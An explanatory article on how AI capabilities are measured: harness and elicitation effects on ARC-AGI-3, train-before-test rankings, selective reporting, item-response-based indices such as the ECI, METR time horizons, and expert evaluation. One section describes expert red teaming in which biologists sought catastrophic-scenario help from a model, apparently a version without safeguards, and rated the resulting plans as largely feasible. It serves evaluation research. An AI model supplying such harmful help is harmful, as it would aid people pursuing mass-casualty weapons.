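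Elicitation includes many such changes: clearer instructions, more tools, a longer time limit, further training on similar tasks. Simply allowing more attempts can have a large effect. If a model succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 89%. This figure is relevant when a program can pick out the successful attempt, as it can with a computer-checked proof, but it overstates the model's usefulness when a person has to find the good answer among the ten.

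Even trivial changes to a prompt can affect a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the marks between fields. For Llama 2 13B, the gap between the best and worst format on a task reached 76 percentage points. That model is old and small, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can score poorly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

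A score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the model's successes are real. Luck, memorised answers and shortcuts can all push the score above the model's ability. The argument also doesn't apply to propensity, because no test conditions are "best" for measuring what a model tends to do.

To tell whether the bound is close to the truth, testers usually put in more effort and see whether the score still rises. This check can fail, because a score that has stopped rising with more reasoning may still rise with a better memory or a better tool. GPT-5.6 Sol got its 7.8% at the maximum reasoning setting, so there was no higher setting to try, and the improvement came from a different kind of change.

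### Equal conditions and best conditions

ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface so that the models can be compared. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which of these results should be the main one reported. The Decoder reports that OpenAI argues a benchmark always measures a model together with some technical setup. ARC Prize accepts that the setup matters, but believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve these games with the minimal interface. They disagree partly about whether memory belongs to the model. If a developer has trained a model to rely on its earlier reasoning, removing that reasoning tests the model under conditions its users may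 never encounter. But if every developer supplies its own software, nobody can tell whether the winner scored higher because of its model or its software.

Arguably, neither harness is neutral, since even equal conditions can suit one model better than another. Models that write good notes do better in the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra developed its own compact notation for these notes, which recorded its position, the state of the game and the next few moves. Writing such notes is a skill, but not the only one that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

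Someone choosing a model for a job should look at results from the test conditions closest to that job. Comparing a new model with its predecessor requires testing both under the same conditions. A safety tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs the available conditions under which the model performs best, since an attacker or an ambitious customer may build a better harness after release.

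Testing a model under the best conditions also has drawbacks. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. For a maze with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no such help. The more closely a harness fits one kind of task, the less we can infer from its score about a task for which nobody has built a harness.

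### Giving every model the same preparation

No harness can correct for differences in how well training has prepared models for a test. Hardt suggested giving every model the same practice before testing, and has tried this on a large scale with two colleagues.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 open models from six families on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, making 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on questions held back from that benchmark.

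To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if they agree on the order of half the pairs of models. Before the extra training, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, so (ignoring ties) they put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. Afterwards it was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had looked like a test of something quite separate, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

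Much of the disagreement between published rankings seems to come from differences in how much the models were trained for each test. If model A beats model B on one reasoning test and loses on another, this may be because A was trained for the first test, rather than because the two models have different strengths.

Zhang and colleagues also measured each model's loss, in bits per byte, on text written in 2025, after the models had come out. Rankings by loss agreed poorly with benchmark rankings at first (τ = 0.48) and much better once every model had trained for the test (τ = 0.74). For base models, the loss before any fine-tuning already predicted the benchmark ranking afterwards (τ = 0.78), but the correlation was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51).

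The range of model sizes helps reconcile these results with the finding that models trained on different text can have equal loss but unequal abilities. The 61 models have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, so a ranking that puts large models above small ones orders most pairs correctly, even if it ranks close competitors badly. Agreement among models of similar quality is therefore likely to be lower than the averages.

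Equal preparation shows only which model would be best after training for a task, which is useful to a company that plans to do that training. Most people use a model as it comes, and it makes no difference to them whether its programming skill came from general ability or extensive practice. The method also requires training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial developers do not readily give. Nobody has yet shown that it would also bring rankings of frontier agents into closer agreement.

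### Choosing which results to publish

Developers choose which benchmarks to put in an announcement, and they seldom choose the same ones. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) found that 63.2% of highlighted benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. There may be innocent reasons for this, since companies build for different uses and new tests keep appearing. But for most of these benchmarks, readers can't use the announcements to compare one developer's results with another's.

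A developer can also choose which run to report. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the highest of the twelve results in ARC Prize's table. Choosing the adapter made a large difference to the score. The effort setting made little difference among the six adapter runs, which all scored at least 96.7%.

Zeng and colleagues used a rule that raises scores more subtly. They ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80 with another model or a higher effort setting, and kept the higher score. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 60 or 100 on each game, so its true average is 80. Under this rule, half the games keep their 100 and the other half average 80 after the rerun, which gives an overall average of 90. Some of Schema's gain from reruns may be real, because the second attempt used a stronger model or setting. The rule can't explain a rise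 from 13% to 95%, but it could easily affect a comparison between two harnesses that both score above 90%.

The best-known dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only one result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which a company can use to train models for the kind of questions visitors ask.

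LMArena, which runs the site, rejected much of this. It replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, that any developer may submit more versions, and that the paper's simulation wrongly treated all versions as equally good. If 27 versions are equally good and chance shifts each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, picking the best is ordinary product development, and most of the released model's rating reflects its quality. Luck and real differences probably both contribute. Votes cast after release should gradually correct for the luck, but not for unequal access to data.

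### What has to accompany a score

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness, but the test conditions differed, so the scores don't establish that the open model is better. The agent played a competition's own set of games, ran on a single graphics card for nine hours, and stored confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files. One of the submissions also used weights that had received further reinforcement learning. The five-point gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

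Before comparing two scores, a reader needs to know:

- *The model:* its exact version, its reasoning setting, and any safeguards that can interrupt a run.
- *The tasks:* which version and which part of the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.78% on the semi-private ones.
- *The harness:* the instructions, the tools, and what the model keeps from earlier steps.
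- *The budget:* the limits on time, tokens, money and attempts, and what happens when a model reaches them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.
- *The preparation:* whether anyone trained the model or designed the harness for this benchmark.
- *The selection:* how many runs, settings and versions the testers tried, and how they chose the one they published.
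- *The scoring:* the rule or judge that turned the results into a number, and the margin of error.
- *The date:* when the test took place, since a model's score can rise after release as people find better ways to use it.

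## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Developers report results on different benchmarks, and they replace saturated ones with tests on which older models would score close to zero. As a result, most pairs of models have no scores we can fairly compare. Several groups therefore combine many benchmarks into a single scale on which they can place every model, whichever benchmarks it was tested on.

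### One equation for models and tests

The method comes from item response theory, which makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply its capability curve to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope of the S-shaped function σ. With a slope of 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 27% when its capability is 1 unit lower, and 88% when it is 2 units higher.

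Nobody can observe C, D or a directly, so a computer searches for the combination of values that comes closest to reproducing all the known scores. This works even for models that never took the same test, as long as other models have taken tests that link them.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model P takes only the easier one and scores 27%. Model Q takes both, scoring 88% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. Model R takes only the harder one and scores 50%. P is 1 unit below the easier benchmark and Q is 2 units above it, so Q is 3 units ahead of P. The harder benchmark is 1 unit above Q, and R is level with it, so R is 1 unit ahead of Q. R is therefore 4 units ahead of P, although they have no benchmark in common. The equation also predicts the missing scores: R should get about 95% on the easier benchmark and P about 2% on the harder one.

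The comparison between P and R depends on Q's scores. If Q had scored 18% on the harder benchmark instead of 27%, perhaps by bad luck, the estimated gap would have been 4.5 units. A single unlucky score matters less when more models take both tests.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65.

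### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairings. Epoch AI then turned the method into a public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index has new fixed points for its scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

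Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

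Scores near 0% or 100% are hard to use. With a slope of 1, going from 98% to 99.5% represents as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 80%, so a few faulty questions could greatly change a model's estimated capability. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It also calculates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit, and publishes their average with a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their positions are fixed to define the scale.

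Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A two-point lead is small. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and the slope of ARC-AGI, models at 166 and 164 should score about 55% and 45%. With WeirdML's slope, they should score 52% and 48%. Newer versions have since taken the lead, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two models in its title as the current top two.

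Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for some fields, and these can reverse the order of models given by the general score. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. A software score of 164 means that the model does as well on software benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general score of 164. Someone choosing a model for programming should therefore probably ignore the general score.

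Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

Problems with the individual scores also affect the index. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but takes other scores from outside sources, which often used different harnesses. The choice of benchmarks matters too. The equation treats each benchmark as a single item, whereas a school exam board would normally analyse every question separately. So splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice, even with the same questions and answers.

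### Anthropic's version

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's program for internal use, and its version is called AECI. The online reference page *Epoch AI* reports that AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Little connects the public and internal results, as in the case where everything depended on model Q, so AECI scores can't be compared with Epoch AI's. Fable 5.1 scores 164 on the public index and Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, scores 161.98 on Anthropic's, but this difference doesn't mean that the two organisations disagree about the model.

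The interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.20 to 169.00, which includes Claude Opus 5's score of 160.73. The best guess is that Mythos 5.1 is slightly more capable, but the numbers are also compatible with a small lead for Opus 5 or a large one for Mythos 5.1. The interval extends 7 points above the estimate for Mythos 5.1 and less than 4 below it, probably because a model close to full marks on many tests could be much better than those tests can show.

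Two models can differ in capability even if the intervals around their scores overlap. If both were tested on the same benchmarks, an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty would shift both scores in the same direction and barely change the gap between them. To judge whether one model is ahead, we would need an interval for the difference between their scores, which may be narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

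Anthropic also uses the index to check whether progress is speeding up, which bears on its release decisions. It divides the recent rate of increase by the earlier rate, and for Claude Mythos Preview this slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. Even the low end would mean progress had almost doubled in speed, but the wide range leaves the size of the change very uncertain.

Ho and colleagues ran a comparable check on their own data and found a break in April 2024, when the yearly gain of the best models rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units, a ratio of 1.95. When they tried the method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. That rate applies to their method, not Anthropic's, but it is a good reason to look for other evidence before believing that progress has sped up by a factor of about two.

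### One ability or several?

Combining benchmarks into a single capability score makes sense only because their scores are highly correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Kearns compares three kinds of statistical model that try to find the abilities behind benchmark scores. Social scientists have used latent factor models, which they took over from research on human intelligence. In the simplest form,

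score = l₁F₁ + l₂F₂ + … + error

where F₁, F₂ and so on are a model's hidden abilities, and l₁, l₂ and so on are constants for how much the benchmark depends on each. The error term allows for luck and faulty questions. Nothing in the equation refers to the size of the model.

To build observational scaling laws, computer scientists find the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of what is left, and so on. These combinations replace model size in a scaling law that predicts performance on another task. Kearns objects that the method has no error term, so it treats random variation in the scores as ability. As a result, the abilities it identifies are hard to interpret and fit the known benchmarks too closely.

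Another problem with both methods is that the main ability they find may largely reflect the number of parameters, since large models do better than small ones at nearly everything. Similarly, if we tested children aged 5 to 15, the older ones would do better at vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing, and a factor analysis of their scores would find one strong "general ability" that was mostly age.

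Kearns's own proposal, the structured capabilities model, assumes that a language model's size affects its hidden abilities and that these affect its scores, with some error. When Kearns applied it to results from a public leaderboard of open models, the dominant factor that seemed to represent size disappeared. The structured capabilities model also fitted better than the usual factor model, after adjusting for complexity, and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

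This finding weakens the idea that C measures one mental faculty, as some psychologists think IQ does. It doesn't make the ECI's ranking wrong, because if a larger model answers more questions of every kind, it deserves a higher place. The finding may apply less to frontier models, which differ in post-training as well as size.

A single scale works even less well when it includes people as well as models. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results, but some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty value fits both. The paper instead gives every test-taker four separate abilities, which should fit the scores better but loses the simple ranking that made the index attractive.

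### Which questions still separate models

Item response theory can also show which questions are worth asking. In the standard theory, the information that a question provides about a test-taker's ability is

information = a² · P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of a correct answer. This is highest when P is 50%. If the chance rises to 98%, the question provides only about a thirteenth as much information, because nearly every capable model gets it right.

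In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study from the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to biology tests to find out what AI can do now that it could not do before. "Dual-use" knowledge can help to make medicines but also weapons. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a group of harder ones still separated the models. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks.

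This result was partly to be expected, since a model can't improve on tasks that its predecessors already solved. It is more worrying that the hard tasks where models improved are the ones thought to matter for misuse. Item response theory can be used to identify tasks that are difficult and informative about models, but not to confirm that they matter for misuse. That requires evidence from laboratories on whether success at these tasks would help someone working there.

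*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies the same approach to 192 models' answers to over 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Just 1% to 3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance. This could make testing much cheaper, and it also suggests that a benchmark with thousands of questions may contain much less independent evidence than its size implies.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

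An ECI of 160 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the other models on the scale. The time horizon, a measure developed by METR, has a more familiar unit. People with relevant skills carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks. The formula, as Lewis (2026) gives it in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, is

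P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

where t is the time that people need for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. This is nearly the same equation as the ECI's. The difference is that a task's difficulty comes from timing people and not from other models' scores.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours, and α is 1 with logarithms to base 2. The model should succeed on 88% of half-hour tasks, 73% of one-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks. It should succeed on 80% of 46-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 46 minutes. All these task lengths are the time a person would take, and the model itself may need only a few minutes for a two-hour task.

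Lewis (August 2026) gives time horizons of 293 minutes (about 5 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes (about 12 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates this high have very wide margins of error, probably because few of the tasks take people that long.

The measure also depends on which people METR times. On tasks from maintaining METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had recruited for timing. If METR timed faster people, the same tasks would count as shorter and every model's horizon would shrink. The tasks are also tidier than most office work, and METR has warned repeatedly that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day's work.

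Lewis describes how a model that becomes more reliable on short tasks can appear less capable. If we change the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed, its 50% time horizon falls by about 25%. This happens because one curve has to fit both short and long tasks. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but raises the 80% horizon.

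Time horizons and the ECI are closely related. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both kinds of score, and kept the rest to check it:

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

Here the horizon is in minutes and C is on their original scale. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, which would multiply the horizon by 7.6 each year, doubling it about every four months. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

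### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis argues that neither of the two charts is right, because neither has real intervals.

In the ECI, the intervals come from the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark scores. With the S-shaped function it uses, a rise from 50% to 88% counts for 2 units and a rise from 88% to 98% counts for 1.9. If scores rose in a straight line with capability instead, the second rise would count for only about a quarter as much as the first. The same scores would therefore indicate steady progress under the S-shaped function but a sharp slowdown under the straight line. The data don't easily distinguish between the two curves. When Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with flat ends, it accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared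 with 86.4% for the S-shaped function.

This may not matter much for the overall picture. Lewis replaced the models' ECI scores with their ranks, which removes the intervals between scores, and the ranks and scores correlated at about 0.97. The effect could be larger for smaller gaps, such as the one between two versions of the same model.

Lewis is more worried about the benchmarks, because their makers design them to separate the models available at the time, so models and tests change together. If models improve more slowly while new tests become more sensitive to small differences, scores can keep rising as fast as before. We can use the equation to separate these changes, but only if we assume that every benchmark has the same shape of curve, differing only in position and slope. Without that assumption, we can recover only the order of the models.

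The apparent acceleration in 2024 is the best example of how the choice of benchmarks could affect measured progress. Around then, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, and benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, which suited these models. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Progress may have sped up, or the scale may have begun to give more weight to what the new models were good at.

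The time horizon also began to rise faster in 2024, but this may not independently confirm an acceleration, because it could result from METR's mix of tasks. METR combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and the best models were moving from the first set to the second at about that time. If success on the longer tasks depends more sharply on ability, the time horizon would rise faster at that point even if ability grew steadily. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, which seems right, because a real acceleration would produce much the same pattern.

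Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, doubts that combining benchmarks corrects their flaws. If 20 benchmarks show the same trend, they may provide only about three independent pieces of evidence, because similar people made them in similar ways. A jump of 20 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, could mean that a model had advanced broadly or that it had learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems.

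Vaintrob is less worried about time horizons, because hours exist outside the test. Lewis replies that an hour may still be a poor unit of ability. As a task gets harder for people, the time they need grows much faster than its difficulty, from seconds for a multiplication they know by heart to weeks for a problem from a doctoral exam. Taken literally, the horizons would also mean that Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by more (426 minutes) than all earlier AI research had achieved (293 minutes). Hours are useful to a manager deciding which tasks to hand over to AI, but this comparison suggests they are a bad measure of how much AI has improved.

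The best defence of the ECI's intervals is that they make successful predictions. Ho and colleagues built the index without any information about dates or human task times, yet it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. A straight line should not fit this well if the spacing of the models were just an accident of the method. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points anywhere on the scale corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Temperature scales also began as conventions. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different readings between their fixed points, and physicists took a long time to develop a scale that did not depend on the liquid.

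This reply justifies using the index to forecast scores and horizons where data are plentiful, but not saying that one model is twice as big an advance as another. The time horizon uses the same kind of curve and the same sort of tasks as many of the benchmarks, so it could agree with the index even if both are distorted in the same way. Epoch AI itself warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

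Five more ECI points currently multiply the odds of success by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. If every test had the same slope, an extra point would multiply the odds by the same factor on all of them, and intervals on the scale would have a consistent meaning. But the scale would still measure only the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, not how useful a given improvement in those odds would be to a scientist or a company.

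### What the order of models can support

Many useful claims depend only on the order of scores, not the distances between them, so they still hold if the scale is stretched or squeezed in a way that preserves that order. If one model is clearly above another, it is probably better at the kinds of tasks in the index. If the margins of error are small enough, we can also say that a model is the best so far, or that one benchmark is harder than another.

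Time lags also don't depend on how we draw the capability scale, because they are measured in units of time. If an open model reaches the level of GPT-5 ten months after GPT-5 came out, the lag is ten months on any scale. Similarly, if a new model matches an old one using a tenth of the training compute, that is a tenfold reduction on any scale, even though nobody can say how much better the new model would have been with the full amount.

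A ranking can't support claims about the size of a jump, or a slope ratio of 1.86 or 4.3. Counting places in the ranking doesn't measure the size of a jump either. Lewis imagines a company with a far better model in reserve. If it releases the model in one step, the top of the ranking moves up by one place. If it instead releases 100 small upgrades over the same six months, the ranking appears to show an unprecedented burst of progress, although the company ends up with the same model on the same day.

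## Expert testing, interviews and staff surveys

Every score in a capability index comes from tasks written in advance, with a rule for marking them. People who examine or work with a model can look beyond these tasks, but they can fool themselves.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of over 150 pages about an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They suspected that the model had seen standard benchmarks in training, so they made up odd tasks. They asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested arranging the eggs in a grid on the book. They also had it write code to draw a unicorn. When they deleted the horn from the code and asked the model to add it again, the model put it on the head. From many such examples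 they concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete artificial general intelligence.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that outsiders couldn't check this, because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data and the public never got the version Microsoft tested. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *The New York Times* that companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity. Bubeck's team had itself called the approach subjective and informal. A single genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task, but examples the researchers picked themselves can't show how often it would succeed.

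Free exploration of this kind is the loosest of several designs.

| Design | Who judges | What they see | How they record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | Anyone with access | Answers to whatever they think of asking | Examples and a general verdict |
| Structured rating | Specialists | Answers to set questions, ideally without the models' names | Marks on a rubric, with comments |
| Expert red teaming | Specialists in a dangerous field | Long sessions in which they seek harmful help | Ratings of the help and of the resulting plan, with a written account |
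| Interviews | An evaluator or manager | What users remember of their work with the model | Notes and a summary |
| Staff survey | Employees | Their own weeks of use | Counts of answers |
| Close reading of failures | Researchers and engineers | Transcripts of sessions that went wrong | Annotated excerpts |

### Twelve physicists and 67 questions

Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, had physicists grade language models on high-temperature superconductivity. Some copper compounds, called cuprates, conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than older superconductors, though even the best must be cooled to about −140 °C. Physicists have published thousands of papers on cuprates since 1986 and still disagree about why they superconduct at these temperatures. A good answer to many questions therefore has to describe the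 disagreement fairly, which makes it hard to write an answer key.

The panel's 12 experts recommended 15 review articles. The team collected the papers cited there, added 28 recent ones and used a language model to pick out the experimental work, which left 1,726 papers. The experts also wrote 67 questions. Some had a definite answer, such as the chemical composition at which one cuprate's electronic structure changes. Others were open, such as what evidence there is for a quantum critical point, where a material would change phase even at absolute zero. For that question, the experts listed ten kinds of evidence that a full answer should include.

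Six systems answered the questions in December 2024. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini could search the web. The other two used the collected papers: NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents its user supplies, and a custom system that could also retrieve figures. Nine of the experts each graded answers to a share of the questions without knowing which system had written them. They scored each answer's balance between competing views, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence as 0 (bad), 1 (OK) or 2 (good). Two experts graded the images. Guo and colleagues kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all six systems on that question and criterion, so a harsh grader could not lower one system's scores more than another's.

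NotebookLM ranked first on balance, completeness and evidence, by statistically significant margins. Guo and colleagues conclude that grounding answers in a vetted literature improves them. That may well be right, but the study supports it less firmly than NotebookLM's lead suggests. The custom system had the same papers, yet its completeness did not differ significantly from that of any web-based system, and the reported p-values suggest that it did worse than three of them on evidence. The researchers had also told NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view, which the balance criterion rewards, so the instruction may explain part of its lead.

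Google staff co-wrote the study and a Google product came first, so it matters that the grading was blind. The published accounts differ on how succinct NotebookLM was. Guo and colleagues write that it was marginally more succinct than the others, but *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, by Venugopalan and Kim (2026), who both worked on the study, calls it the least succinct.

The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. Every system answered the question about chemical composition well. On the question about quantum critical points, even the systems that had the papers missed relevant experiments whose authors hadn't used that phrase. When asked how electrons pair up in cuprates, NotebookLM cited early evidence that later papers in its own collection had overturned. It also attributed a finding about pairing to neutron scattering, although that method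 can't measure pairing and none of the cited papers mentioned it. The two systems that showed images mostly chose them by caption or took them from unscientific websites. Neither found the image that shows a physicist that a vortex in a cuprate is about 100 ångströms across.

A newcomer to the field would probably not have noticed any of this, especially since the answers sounded authoritative. A grade of 1 out of 2 would not have shown it either.

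The grades are weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger than those of December 2024. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to repeat, because the same few people must spend hours on each new model. They also graded only first answers, though several experts said follow-up questions produced better ones.

### What biologists found in Mythos 5.1

Expert red teaming tests how much a model helps a specialist reach a goal. Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemistry to work out catastrophic scenarios with help from Mythos 5.1. They rated the model's help from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3, where 3 means that a motivated expert could carry it out without major changes. They judged the plans largely feasible. The biologists' median rating for the model's help was 2, which means that it saved an expert meaningful time.

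Anthropic concluded from the sessions that the model couldn't replace a leading specialist, and named four weaknesses. The model seems more capable if we look only at question sets. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 58%, while human experts averaged 22%.

Its original ideas were weak. It reliably recombined published knowledge but tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it. Questions with an answer key can't reveal this weakness, because someone must already know the answers.

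The model also showed poor strategic judgement. It built on whatever approach the user suggested, so its answers were weak when the question was weak. It dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and overlooked how errors accumulate over a long project. Exams can miss some of these weaknesses because the person who writes the question has already decided what is worth asking, and the exam ends before an early mistake can affect later steps.

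The model also sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, although it almost never invented a reference, which is an improvement. An automatic check that the paper exists would miss this kind of error, and so would a reader who had never read the paper.

Finally, its plans were badly calibrated. It presented guesses as firm figures, some wrong by a factor of ten or more, and designed work that did not fit the laboratory space or staff the user had described. If a test marks only the final answer, a lucky guess earns the same credit as a careful estimate.

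Each of these faults could be tested automatically. A benchmark could include questions with a false premise, or compare a model's summary of a paper with the paper. But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can write a test for it, and open-ended work with experts is most useful at that stage.

The findings call for caution because most participants used an earlier version of the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. Science fellows at the company, who also tested the model, disagreed with the experts on one point. They found that it did push back on weak ideas and helped to sort good options from bad. The experts' bad ideas may have been harder to recognise, or the fellows may have been easier to satisfy.

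The model looked more useful in a separate exercise. Five biologists, each paired with someone experienced in using language models, used it to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Only two teams included a plant disease specialist. Independent graders gave those two slightly higher marks but couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and one team of generalists beat a specialist team on every measure. Specialists still caught things the model had not flagged, such as a conflict between resistance genes acting on connected pathways. The exercise suggests that a list of weaknesses can make a model sound less useful than it is, but five teams are too few to measure how much expertise the model can replace.

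### A tutorial that kept being wrong

The system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 model, contains two further designs. Automated tasks could no longer show whether the model could do the job of Anthropic's research staff, because it had passed the human thresholds on nearly all of them. Anthropic concluded that it could not, relying mainly on the judgement of one manager who had talked to employees and watched their work. The company admits that the basis for such a judgement is hard to show outsiders, so it published three examples of the model failing in daily work.

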